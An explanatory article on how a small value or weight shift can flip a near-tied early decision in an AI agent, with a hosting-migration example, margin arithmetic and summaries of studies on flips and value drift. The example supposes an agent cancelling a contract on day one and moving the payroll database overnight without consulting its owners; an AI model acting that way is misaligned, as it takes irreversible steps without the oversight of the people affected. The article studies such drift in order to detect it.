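# How one flipped early decision can change everything an AI agent does afterwards

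## What it means for one early decision to change a whole task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such a system makes plans to reach goals and works with little or no human oversight. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and passes the results back. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" to mean the model and its harness together. This matters when comparing two versions of an agent, because an update may change the model or the harness.

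A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received during one run. The outcome is separate. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by reporting that it booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Two trajectories can also reach the same outcome by very different routes, and people often object to the route.

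A small update sometimes makes an agent handle a familiar task in an entirely different way. The agent may be nearly the same as before, except that one early decision changed and led it to follow a different plan throughout the task.

### The hosting example

Suppose a company gives an agent two weeks to cut its hosting bill, which is what it pays an outside firm to run its websites and internal software. Under Plan A, the agent consults the team responsible for each service, such as payroll or the login page, and moves the services to a cheaper host one at a time. Under Plan B, it cancels the old contract on day one and moves everything at once.

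| | Speed | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: consult, then move one at a time | 4 | 8 |
| Plan B: cancel, then move everything at once | 9 | 3 |

The agent's ranking of the plans depends on its value weights, which are how much each consideration counts in its choices. With these scores, the plans tie when speed and caution count equally, so an agent that leans slightly towards caution starts with Plan A and one that leans slightly towards speed starts with Plan B. The scores are invented to describe which plan the agent picks and how close it came to picking the other. A language model need not compute anything like a scorecard before it acts.

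### Model weights and value weights

"Weight" has another meaning in this field. Model weights are the numbers inside the neural network that training repeatedly adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Even a small language model can have billions of them, and nobody can read from them how much caution counts. An observer has to infer value weights from many choices, roughly as an economist infers how much commuters value their time from the tolls they pay.

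An investigator who confuses a change in the model's weights with a change in the agent's general tendencies will look for the cause in the wrong place. An agent can favor speed more strongly after reading a record of its own past successes, even though its weights haven't changed, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. An engineer who rounds the weights to save memory can also accidentally flip one nearly tied decision without making the agent favor speed more in general.

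### The claim and its three parts

The claim is that a small value shift reverses a choice that was already close, that the agent then commits to the other plan, and that the cause is hard to identify from the resulting behaviour. Any one of these parts could be false even if the other two are true.

The clearest evidence that decisions can flip easily comes from choices far smaller than plans. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of them. Felicio ran each original and its copy on the same text and checked at each position whether both ranked the same next token (a word or piece of a word) first. The share of positions where the top choice changed tracked total variation, a measure of how far the probabilities had moved, at a median ratio of 1.05. The top choice flips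 only when the probabilities shift by more than the gap between the leading tokens, so small disturbances can reverse near-ties but not clear preferences.

At the fragile positions, compression narrowed that gap about as often as it widened it, so the damage appears to have no consistent direction. Such damage can also switch an agent from Plan A to Plan B, so a single switch is weak evidence of a shift in values. The evidence is stronger if the updated agent also tends to favour speed in other close decisions.

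The evidence is mixed on whether an early decision commits an agent to an outcome. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions by moving through a network of facts one link at a time, and compared three methods of choosing the next link. When they forced a correct first step, the three methods performed equally well. When they forced a trap, a step that scores well immediately but leads somewhere bad, all three failed, so the first step determined the result. But the default model was Llama 3.1 8B, small and old by 2026 standards, and the environment had no randomness.

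Agents that search the web often change course. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an explicit change of direction in 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Those agents could only search and read pages, so they lost little but time when they dropped a line of inquiry. An agent that cancels a contract to switch to Plan B may be unable to return to Plan A by day three. Neither result applies directly to the hosting task, so an investigator has to test for commitment there.

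Tracing an outcome back to the decision that caused it is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and the training method must work out which actions earned them. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which deals with this problem, a strategy chosen in the first turn can have effects that appear only many turns later, and the causal chain from action to outcome becomes increasingly indirect.

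In the hosting example, the agent's later behaviour also makes a small shift in its values look like a big one. On day nine of Plan B, the agent moves the payroll database overnight without asking the payroll team. The old host will switch off its machines on Friday, so by now waiting for an answer may be riskier than going ahead. An agent with the old value weights might well do the same in that position. But someone reading the trajectory sees a reckless agent and infers that it has become much less cautious.

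### Where small value shifts come from

Further fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on chosen examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models of seven to eight billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers. On questions covered in training, the models favored the more common answer more heavily than the mixture did. This amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Agents usually reason before they act, so the result with reasoning is probably the better guide to their behavior.

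In another test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned trained models on the answers of the group they agreed with less. On average, between 20% and 84% of the answers that had matched the group they agreed with more changed to match the other group, depending on how the earlier training had gone. The test deliberately tried to change survey answers, so its results can't be used to estimate how a routine update affects an agent.

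Models can also pick up a lean less deliberately, which may matter more in practice. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models only on a larger model's answers to maths, commonsense and general-knowledge questions, and the smaller models still picked up the larger one's political, educational or religious lean. A team that uses another model to write training data for its hosting agent could make the agent favour speed in the same way, though Liu and colleagues did not measure speed or caution. Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. In *Value Drifts* (2025), the same base model acquired different value profiles from two common collections of example conversations, both meant mainly to teach it to follow instructions. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed those profiles little.

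Learning during use can shift an agent's choices without any training. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents maths problems and let them either call a coding tool, which took 0.7 units off their reward, or reason directly, which took off 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. In each round the agents worked on simple problems, where skipping the tool usually earned more, and the record of their choices and rewards went into the next prompt. Han and colleagues then tested them on hard problems. The small model Qwen3-4B used the tool on 45.2% of these at the start and on 24.8% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.3%. Tool use fell further, from 57.3% to 17.2%, in a copy first trained to use the tool.

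The model weights stayed fixed through all five rounds. The agents came to act as if saving cost mattered more and reliability mattered less, which fits the definition of a value shift. But they may simply have come to believe the tool was unnecessary. A changed belief and a changed priority would lead to the same choice, so telling them apart would take further tests.

### Two explanations that resemble a flip

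Many small errors can add up to a very different run without any single decisive moment. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) measured this in models that update their own weights while running. One model generated about 128,000 tokens and learned from its own text, while a copy discarded each update. Early on, the two predicted human-written text about equally well, and a gap opened only after many more updates. In the hosting task, the equivalent would be an agent that starts on Plan A, skips one consultation because the owner is on holiday, then skips two more, and by the second week consults nobody.

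If one flip explains the change in an agent's behaviour, restoring Plan A at that step should bring back most of the old behaviour, whereas no single step has that effect if the change accumulated gradually. Both can happen in the same task. An agent may flip to Plan B on day one and then make a series of small mistakes that would not have been possible under Plan A.

A changed environment can also make it look as if the agent has changed. If the list of service owners has gone missing, Plan A is much less cautious than before, so an agent with exactly the old value weights may pick Plan B. Comparing both versions of the agent on an identical history rules out this explanation. Felicio did this by having the original and the copy read the same text.

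For an agent, the history includes its instructions and the list of tools it can call. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which consists of its trained parameters and architecture, from the system, which adds other components such as the interface. A release note that mentions only a "small update" may describe a change to either. If a release changed both the model and the agent's instructions, an investigator should first run the new model with the old instructions.

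### The order of the investigation

The quick checks come first because they can end the inquiry. If Plan A led by a wide margin, a small value shift could not have reversed the choice. If the old version already picked Plan B in a third of its runs, the two trajectories that prompted the inquiry may differ by chance. Replaying long runs or searching the training data is worthwhile only if the flip passes these checks. Judging how serious the flip is comes after that.

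The lower rows of the table have less evidence behind them. None of these studies follows a single agent from a value shift to a flipped decision to a different plan.

| Step | In the hosting example | Kind of evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how close the decision was | Work out how much more speed must count before Plan B leads | Arithmetic, plus token-level measurements by Felicio |
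| Check that the update flipped it | Give both versions the same history and compare their choices | Experiments on single tokens (Felicio) and survey answers (Liu and colleagues) |
| Separate the flip from run-to-run variation | Run each version many times and count how often it picks Plan B | Practical guidance from Anthropic, which advises several trials per task |
| Check for commitment | See whether an agent on Plan B ever reopens the choice | Agent experiments with opposite results (Wang and colleagues; Li and colleagues) |
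| Test whether the one decision explains the difference | Put Plan A back at that step and let the new version continue | Forced first steps in a simple environment (Wang and colleagues) |
| Trace the flip to its source | Find the data or the update that made speed count for more | Links from training data to survey answers and expressed values, with no agent plans involved (Liu and colleagues; *Value Drifts*) |

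## Measuring how close the decision is to flipping

The margin of a decision is how far the preferred option leads the runner-up. An investigator can calculate it directly in the hosting example, but for a real agent they have to estimate it from the agent's choices and the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers.

### The tipping point in the hosting example

Let w be the weight on speed, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on caution. Plan A scores 4 on speed and 8 on caution, so its total is 4w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 4w. Plan B scores 9 on speed and 3 on caution, so its total is 9w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 6w. The two totals are equal at w = 0.5, where both are 6.

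Now suppose an update moves w from 0.49 to 0.51. Before the update, Plan A leads 6.04 to 5.94. Afterwards, Plan B leads 6.06 to 5.96. The agent's best available score barely changes, from 6.04 to 6.06, but the caution score of the plan it carries out drops from 8 to 3. For a person who gives speed a weight of only 0.2, the value of the result falls from 7.2 to 4.2.

Plan B gains 10 points on Plan A for each unit of w, so dividing Plan A's lead by 10 gives the increase in w that would erase it. At w = 0.49, Plan A leads by 0.1 points, so an increase of 0.01 would erase the lead. At w = 0.3, Plan A leads by 2 points, and w would have to rise by 0.2. An update that adds 0.02 to w therefore switches the agent at 0.49 to Plan B but leaves the agent at 0.3 on Plan A.

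The divisor depends on how different the plans are. If one plan gained only 1 point on the other per unit of w, closing a margin of 0.10 would take a shift of 0.1 in w, ten times as much. A decision between sharply different plans therefore flips more easily than a decision between similar plans with the same margin.

### Smooth scores and sudden changes of plan

Research on multi-objective planning deals with the same situation for any number of plans and considerations. Each plan's total is a straight line when plotted against w, and the best achievable total is the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is convex and piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight segments joined at corners, with the slope increasing from each segment to the next. The edge has no gaps, so a small change in w always makes a small change in the best total. But the best plan stays the same along each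 segment and changes at the corners.

In the hosting example, the edge follows Plan A's line down to a score of 6 at w = 0.5, then follows Plan B's line up. The caution score is 8 for any w below 0.5 and 3 for any w above it.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that are best under at least one set of weights. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, so each hosting plan corresponds to one. Adding a policy to the set can make the jumps smaller. Suppose a Plan C moves the services in three batches and consults only the owners of critical ones, scoring 7 on speed and 6 on caution. Its total is 6 + w, the highest of the three when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Caution now falls in two steps as w rises, from 8 to 6 and then from 6 to 3, and an agent at w = 0.49 is no longer near a border.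 An investigator who overlooks a plan the agent was considering will get the margin wrong.

An agent could in principle avoid the jump by choosing at random between Plan A and Plan B, but this would not raise its weighted total. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) proves that for every set of weights, some policy without randomness is among the best. At w = 0.5, a coin toss between the plans averages 6, the same as either plan, but at any other weight it does worse than the leading plan.

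All of this assumes that the agent adds up weighted scores, but the survey also covers agents that don't. One such agent judges each option by its lowest score. If the only alternative to Plans A and B were a Plan D with 6 on speed and 5 on caution, no weight would give Plan D the best weighted total. It would reach only 5.5 at w = 0.5 and fall further behind at other weights. But an agent that compares lowest scores would choose Plan D, which has a lowest score of 5, against 4 for Plan A and 3 for Plan B. A language model may not add up scores at all, so the tipping point of 0.5 can't be used to predict when a real agent's decision would flip.

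Borders between plans, where a small change switches the agent from one plan to another, are usually sparse. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) observe in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* that a small change in a task usually changes the optimal policy slightly and only sometimes changes it abruptly. Any one decision is therefore unlikely to be close to a border, but an agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a task has many chances to come close to one.

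### What *The Policy Cliff* proves

The hosting scorecard rates whole plans, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent usually receives a reward for each action, and an early choice matters mainly through the rewards that come later. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) works out how a slight change in the reward affects the best policy in that setting.

In Xu's analysis, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows if the agent acts optimally from then on. Each step into the future multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less.

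By a standard result, if no single reward changes by more than δ, then no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). This bound is the sum of the largest possible changes at each step, which are δ now, γδ at the next step, γ²δ at the one after, and so on. The multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Action values therefore change continuously with the rewards, but in a task with a long horizon, a tiny change in every reward can add up to a noticeable change in the value of the first action.

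In the worst case under this bound, the leader loses δ/(1 − γ) and the runner-up gains as much, so a lead of more than twice that amount can't flip. With γ = 0.99 and rewards that change by at most 0.001, any lead above 0.2 is safe. A smaller lead may also survive, since the actual changes may be less harmful than the worst case.

Xu then turns from values to choices. If one action is the only best one, and remains so for all sufficiently similar rewards, the policy changes continuously with the reward. Because a language model chooses from a finite set of separate tokens, continuity here means that a small enough change in the reward doesn't change the choice.

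The guarantee fails when two actions are tied. Xu proves this by taking two equally good actions, of which the policy picks the first, and adding a tiny amount ε to the value of the second. Xu then works backwards to find rewards that would produce these new values. They differ from the original rewards by at most ε(1 + γ), which is less than 2ε. However small ε is, the second action is now strictly better, so the optimal policy must switch to it. Splitting the choice evenly between tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because the second action's probability still rises from 50% to 100%.

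The proof shows that an arbitrarily small change can break a tie in favour of the second action. Other changes of the same size may have no effect, such as one that raises both values equally. Whether a decision flips therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. An agent at w = 0.49 flips if an update adds 0.02 to the weight on speed, but subtracting 0.02 keeps it on Plan A and moves it further from flipping.

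### Random choice softens the jump

Language models normally choose with some randomness, and Xu shows that the right kind of randomness removes the jump. Entropy regularization produces it by adding a bonus to the reward for spreading probability over several actions. The best policy then follows a softmax rule, picking each option with a probability proportional to exp(value / temperature). The agent picks the highest-valued option nearly every time at a low temperature and chooses more evenly at a high one.

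Applied to whole plans in the hosting example, the softmax rule gives these probabilities:

| Weight on speed | Plan A's score | Plan B's score | Chance of Plan B at temperature 0.05 | Chance of Plan B at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7.20 | 4.20 | almost 0% | 4.7% |
| 0.49 | 6.04 | 5.94 | 12% | 47.5% |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 5.96 | 6.06 | 88% | 52.5% |
| 0.80 | 4.80 | 7.80 | almost 100% | 95.3% |

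At temperature 0.05, the shift from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the chance of Plan B from 12% to 88%. Someone who runs each version of the agent once will probably see Plan A from the old version and Plan B from the new one, so the change will look abrupt. At temperature 1, the same shift raises the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is too small to detect in a few runs of each version.

Xu proves that under entropy regularization the probabilities change by at most the change in reward divided by 2α(1 − γ), where α is the temperature and γ is the discount factor. If the hosting decision is a single choice with nothing to discount, γ is 0. The shift changes each plan's score by at most 0.12, so at temperature 1 the bound is 6 percentage points, close to the actual change of 5. At temperature 0.05 the bound is 120 points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than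 100. Entropy regularization makes the probabilities change continuously instead of jumping, but at low temperatures the change can be almost as abrupt.

With a gentler slope, the agent sometimes picks an option it rates as clearly worse. At temperature 1, an agent with a weight of 0.2 on speed still cancels the contract on day one in nearly 5% of runs, although Plan A leads by 3 points. Randomness smooths only the average over many runs, and each company that uses the agent still gets either Plan A with a caution score of 8 or Plan B with a score of 3.

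When developers train language models, they more commonly penalise the model for moving away from the one they started with. Xu points out that this penalty also breaks ties, in favour of what the starting model tended to do. The table's temperatures aren't a guide to the temperature a user sets when running a language model, because the user's setting applies to each token and the table's temperatures apply to whole plans.

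### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a known reward, which trained language models are not. Xu acknowledges that real training constantly adds noise, because each update uses a small sample of data, and that it shapes behaviour only in situations that come up during training.

Xu also tested a large text-and-image model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, trained with three reward models for safety, human values and general requests. Two versions trained on the same data, with only a slight change to the safety reward model, performed very differently on safety and values benchmarks outside the training data. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data produced a third version that also differed widely from the first. These results fit the theory, but Xu compares only one trained model per condition, so chance variation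 between training runs may explain part of the difference. Benchmark scores also don't show which decisions flipped or how close they had been to flipping.

Xu also reinterprets some experiments by other researchers as evidence. In one, Aggarwal and Welleck gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 points for every token by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to keep to the requested length. Xu presents this as a small penalty breaking a tie, since short and long correct solutions earn the same reward when only correctness counts. However, missing the target by 1,000 tokens loses the model 0.3 points, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small changes in reward.

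Game-playing programs provide more direct evidence of flips in imperfect learners. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each joystick action and choosing the highest. A single training update changed the top action in about 9% of situations for one type of program and 6% for another. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates would change the choice in 10% of situations, the median guess was 1,000.

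Most of these switches were between actions with different effects, so interchangeable buttons don't explain them. A training method that widens the margin between the best action and the rest reduced the switching substantially. This supports using the margin to judge how easily a choice will flip, even in a network that is far from optimal.

Near-ties in a deep network can also flip as a side effect of learning something else, with no change in what the training rewards. In one of the programs Schaul and colleagues studied, each update used only 32 recorded moves, yet it changed choices in many other situations. Choices kept switching when they held the training data fixed, but did so much less often when they replaced deep learning with a simpler linear method.

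Many of those flips were harmless. In Pong, about 5% of choices still changed with every update after performance had levelled off. The networks had at most 5.5 million parameters and didn't process language, so the percentages don't apply to present-day agents.

### Does a near-tie mean that little is at stake?

When two plans are almost tied, the choice between them matters little by the agent's own valuation. At w = 0.49, the agent values Plan B 0.10 points less than Plan A.

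How much other people lose from a flipped decision depends on their own weights. For someone who gives speed a weight of v, switching from Plan A to Plan B changes the value of the result by 10v − 5 points. That is zero at v = 0.5, a loss of 3 at v = 0.2 and a gain of 3 at v = 0.8. A flip at a near-tie therefore does little harm to people who share the agent's weights, but it can hurt people whose weights differ.

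If the company's weight on speed is 0.2 and the agent's was 0.49, they disagreed well before the update. Both preferred Plan A, the company by 3 points and the agent by 0.1, so the agent's behaviour on this task didn't show the difference. The update then added 0.02 to a disagreement of 0.29, so reversing it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Training can also produce near-ties because the reward leaves out something people care about. Xu argues that ties are widespread when a reward checks only the final answer, since many routes to the same answer get the same reward. A model may then answer correctly but ignore the user's formatting instructions, because nothing in its reward favoured following them. In the hosting task, a reward based only on the final bill would make Plans A and B tie whenever they saved the same amount. The payroll team's interest in being consulted would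 not affect the reward, so a trivial influence could settle the choice.

The objection holds for some decisions. Whether the agent moves the staff wiki before or after the photo archive may be a near-tie because the order affects nobody. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to compare how the plans affect the people involved, which the margin doesn't measure.

### Estimating the margin in a real agent

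The investigator finds the earliest step where the two trajectories follow different plans, then saves the agent's full history up to that step. All the measurements start from that saved history.

The simplest measurement is repeated sampling. The investigator lets the agent continue from the saved point 100 times, stops each run once the agent has chosen a plan, and counts the choices. If the agent chooses Plan B in 12 runs, the true rate probably lies between 7% and 20%. If it never chooses Plan B, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

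Counting how often the agent picks each plan doesn't show how large a shift in its values would reverse its preference. In the softmax example, a 12% chance of Plan B corresponds to a lead of 0.1 points for Plan A at temperature 0.05 and of 2 points at temperature 1. To reach a tie, the agent at temperature 0.05 needs a shift of 0.01 in its weight on speed, and the agent at temperature 1 needs a shift of 0.2. The investigator can tell such agents apart by raising the cost of delay in small steps, for example by adding a daily fee at the old host, and noting where the agent starts to choose Plan B more than half the time. If a trivial fee is enough, the original decision was close.

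Log-probabilities give a finer measure of how close the decision is. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and the log-probability is the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives one answer 88% and the other 12%, the gap between their log-probabilities is about 2. An investigator can measure this gap without collecting many samples, and can also detect options too rare to turn up in 100 runs. Felicio uses such gaps to measure single-token flips in compressed models.

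The probability of a plan is harder to measure than that of a token, because an agent can begin Plan B with "I'll cancel the contract", "First, let's give notice" or a direct tool call, and Plan A may start with some of the same words. Investigators usually deal with this by forcing an answer. They interrupt the agent, add a line asking it to name Plan 1 or Plan 2, and compare the probabilities of the two labels. They then swap the labels and ask again, to guard against a preference for one label.

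When an agent reasons before it acts, the measurement depends on when the investigator interrupts the reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid described in text. At each step it received the whole grid, reasoned, and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers cut off the reasoning behind 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each, usually about 20 tokens apart. At every cut they forced an answer and recorded the probabilities of the four moves, which gave 98,310 readings.

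The model changed its preferred move an average of 6.0 times per decision before settling. Okcu and colleagues use "commitment" to mean the point in a single piece of reasoning after which the preferred move no longer changes, not whether an agent keeps to a plan over many days. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the move that the model eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

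Okcu and colleagues found a sentence in the reasoning that stated the final choice in 753 of the decisions. The preference had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Part of this lag may come from how models write, since they tend to put conclusions near the end. Even so, an investigator who searches the reasoning for the sentence where the agent decides will usually find a point after the preference had settled.

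Even when the model partway through gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9% chance that its preference would later switch away from that move. A single reading can therefore make a decision look safer than it was, while a series of readings shows whether the model ever preferred Plan B, and how late.

The switches seldom followed a corrected mistake about the grid. For some decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model at each point about walls, the key and the door. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with one of those answers becoming correct or incorrect. If hosting agents behave similarly, an investigator can't assume that an agent switched to Plan B because it had learned or misread a fact about the services.

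Forcing an answer can also change the preference being measured. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a neutral sentence that named no move, the model's preferred move changed in 9.6% of cases. A sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct had a far stronger effect. Among cases where the model finally made a different move, this sentence made the second choice the preferred move every time if the final move's probability was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was 0.95 or higher. The line that forces an answer should therefore avoid hinting at either plan, and the investigator should try several wordings. If the preferred plan changes with the wording, the margin is too small for this method to measure.

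Estimating how much the agent values each option from its past choices is less promising. Okcu and colleagues fitted a model of how much gpt-oss-20b valued each position in the grid, using its internal activity and the moves it made after reasoning. On positions left out of the fitting, the model correctly predicted 45.2% of the moves, while random guessing among four moves would average 25%. That isn't accurate enough to reliably locate a near-tie. In three cases, the agent also chose to move in a direction that it correctly said was blocked, so its actions didn't always follow from what it could report.

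The grid had four fixed moves and deterministic rules. A hosting agent writes its own list of options, so the investigator has to supply the alternatives when forcing an answer. It is useful to let the agent answer freely in a few runs, because the real runner-up may be an option the investigator left out, such as Plan C.

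## Checking whether the weight change flipped the decision

A narrow margin makes a flip possible but doesn't show that the update caused one. To find out, the investigator gives the old and updated versions of the agent the same history and compares their choices. The investigator then repeats the comparison with copies of the old version that have random noise added to their weights. If the noisy copies switch to Plan B as readily as the updated version does, the switch is poor evidence that the update changed the agent's values.

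### Comparing both versions on one history

The investigator can reuse the history saved for measuring the margin. They load it into the old and updated versions of the model, let each continue 100 times, and count how often each version picks each plan. Suppose the old version picks Plan B in 12 runs and the updated version picks it in 88. A changed environment can't explain the difference, because both versions started from the same history.

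The histories stop being identical once the agents start to reason, because each version then continues from its own reasoning. To see whether the update changed the reasoning or the choice that follows it, the investigator can collect reasoning from each version, give it to both, and force an answer. With invented figures, the chance of Plan B might look like this:

| | Given the old version's reasoning | Given the updated version's reasoning |
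|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 12% | 85% |
| Updated version answers | 15% | 88% |

Here the update mostly changed the reasoning. Both versions pick the plan that the reasoning favours, and changing which version answers moves the result by only 3 percentage points. If changing the answering version had moved the result by 73 points and changing the reasoning had moved it by 3, the update would have changed how the agent chooses from the same reasoning, and someone who only read the reasoning would miss that change. The test is imperfect because a model may respond oddly to text in another model's style.

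### A noise control of matched size

Any change to billions of weights disturbs an agent's choices somewhat. The investigator uses a noise control to estimate how much of the jump from 12 runs to 88 a random change would produce. They make, say, 20 copies of the old version, add different random numbers to the weights of each, and put every copy through the same 100 runs.

The noise should match the update in size, but the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of size here. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that fine-tuning moves a model within a very small set of directions, and that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Noise that moves the weights the same distance may therefore affect the model's output much less than the update did.

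Matching the effect on the output is safer. The investigator measures how much the two versions' token probabilities differ on records of unrelated tasks, then scales the noise until each noisy copy differs from the old version by the same amount. The hosting decision has to be excluded from this step, because otherwise the scaling would make the noise disturb that decision about as much as the update did, and the control would be useless.

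| Plan B with old version | Plan B with updated version | Plan B across 20 noisy copies | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 6 to 25 of 100 | The update pushed this decision harder than random noise does |
| 12 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 3 to 93 of 100 | The decision is fragile, and many disturbances would flip it |
| 12 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 6 to 25 of 100 | The update didn't flip this decision, so the cause is probably elsewhere |

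If the update were just another random disturbance, it would produce more Plan B runs than any of the 20 noisy copies about one time in 21, or 5% of the time. With only five copies, that would happen one time in six.

### Token flips in 802 disturbed copies

In a study published in October 2026, Felicio examined how many choices a disturbance of a given size should flip. The study covered 19 models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and 802 disturbed copies of them. Felicio disturbed the models in nine ways, including rounding the weights to fewer bits, setting small weights to zero, removing whole layers and adding random noise.

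For most of the texts, the original model first generated an answer, always taking its top token. The copy then processed that answer and computed its own probabilities at every position, but never continued from its own choices. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The flip rate is the share of positions where the two models' top tokens differ.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in every token's probability. Suppose the original gives "cancel" 55%, "consult" 40% and "wait" 5%, while the copy gives them 45%, 48% and 7%. The changes are 10, 8 and 2 points, so the total variation is 10 points. The top choice has also flipped from "cancel" to "consult".

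Averaged over a whole text, total variation and the share of positions that flipped were nearly equal, although a single position can have a large total variation without a flip. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy whose probabilities move by 2 points on average therefore changes its top token at about 2% of positions. The ratio averaged 1.00 on maths problems and 1.21 on Wikipedia text.

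Reports on compressed models usually give another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is harder to convert into flips. When a small disturbance doubles, the gap between the two leading tokens moves twice as far, but the KL divergence grows fourfold, so flips rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A few badly disturbed tokens can also dominate the average KL divergence. Felicio compared pairs of copies, from different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

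### Why near-ties set the flip rate

Felicio approximates the flip rate by multiplying the density of margins near zero by the average distance the margin moves at those positions, then dividing by two, because only about half of the movements narrow the margin and only those can cause a flip.

For one model, Gemma-3-4B, Felicio put the density at about 0.1 per unit of log-probability. A disturbance that moves the gaps by 0.2 on average would then flip about 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 2, or 1%, of the top choices. The same disturbance would flip twice as many in a model with twice as many near-ties.

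Under moderate disturbances, the top two tokens swapped places in about 87% of flips. In the rest, a third token took the lead, just as Plan C could overtake Plans A and B in the hosting example.

Felicio also proves that a flip at any position requires a total variation of at least half the probability margin. Suppose "cancel" led in the original and "consult" leads in the copy. The probability "cancel" lost and the probability "consult" gained must together at least equal the original lead of "cancel" over "consult". That lead is at least as large as the margin, which is the lead of "cancel" over the runner-up. Neither the loss nor the gain can exceed the total variation, the total amount of probability that moved, so twice the total variation must be at least as large as the margin. Felicio checked this at 2.76 million flipped positions and found no exception.

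The investigator can use the lemma to rule out a flip quickly. If the old version's forced answer is 88% Plan A and 12% Plan B, the margin is 76 points, and a flip needs a total variation of at least half that, or 38 points. An update that moves the forced answer by only 5 points can't have flipped the decision. If the split were 51% to 49%, a movement of 1 point would be enough to reach a tie.

Across whole texts, the copies reached a median of 16% of the flips the limit allows, so the ratio near 1 is an observed pattern that no theorem guarantees. The pattern has held up fairly well. Felicio wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on programming answers, and their ratios fell between 0.98 and 1.05. In a later test of three new models with compression software in actual use, 37 of 38 copies stayed within the earlier range, but one model's median ratio on code was 0.91.

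Models usually calculate in a 16-bit number format that is too coarse to separate very close scores. In a typical case, the two leading tokens tied exactly at 1.16% of positions. Felicio recalculated the final scores at higher precision before studying margins, and an investigator comparing the labels "Plan 1" and "Plan 2" should do the same.

### From tokens to plans

The flip rate counts changes in the top token, and most of these leave a plan intact. At a rate of 2%, a 500-token plan contains about ten positions where the top token has changed. Replacing "cancel" with "terminate" makes no difference to the company, but a change from "consult" to "cancel" may lead to Plan B.

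Two copies can have similar flip rates and very different abilities. When Felicio removed weights from Gemma-3-4B with two different methods, the resulting copies changed nearly the same number of tokens on maths problems, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Teacher forcing also hides the later effects of a flip, because it puts the copy back on the original text at every position. In a real run, the agent continues from its changed token, so one flip alters everything it reads afterwards.

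Felicio didn't test fine-tuned models and warns that they need checking. The ratio should stay near 1 for changes that disturb token scores roughly as random noise does, but fine-tuning is meant to move the scores in a chosen direction. An investigator can therefore use the flip rate to estimate how many choices a random disturbance of a given size would change, but not how many an update to the agent's values would change.

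Average test scores can't fill this gap, because they often stay the same while individual choices change. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) compressed models to between 5 and 6 bits per weight and kept the average total variation to 1 point or less. By Felicio's ratio, that is about one changed top token per 100 positions, so mild compression leaves most choices unchanged. For some models, scores on standard tests stayed within normal variation even at 3.3 bits, well below the level needed for such close agreement.

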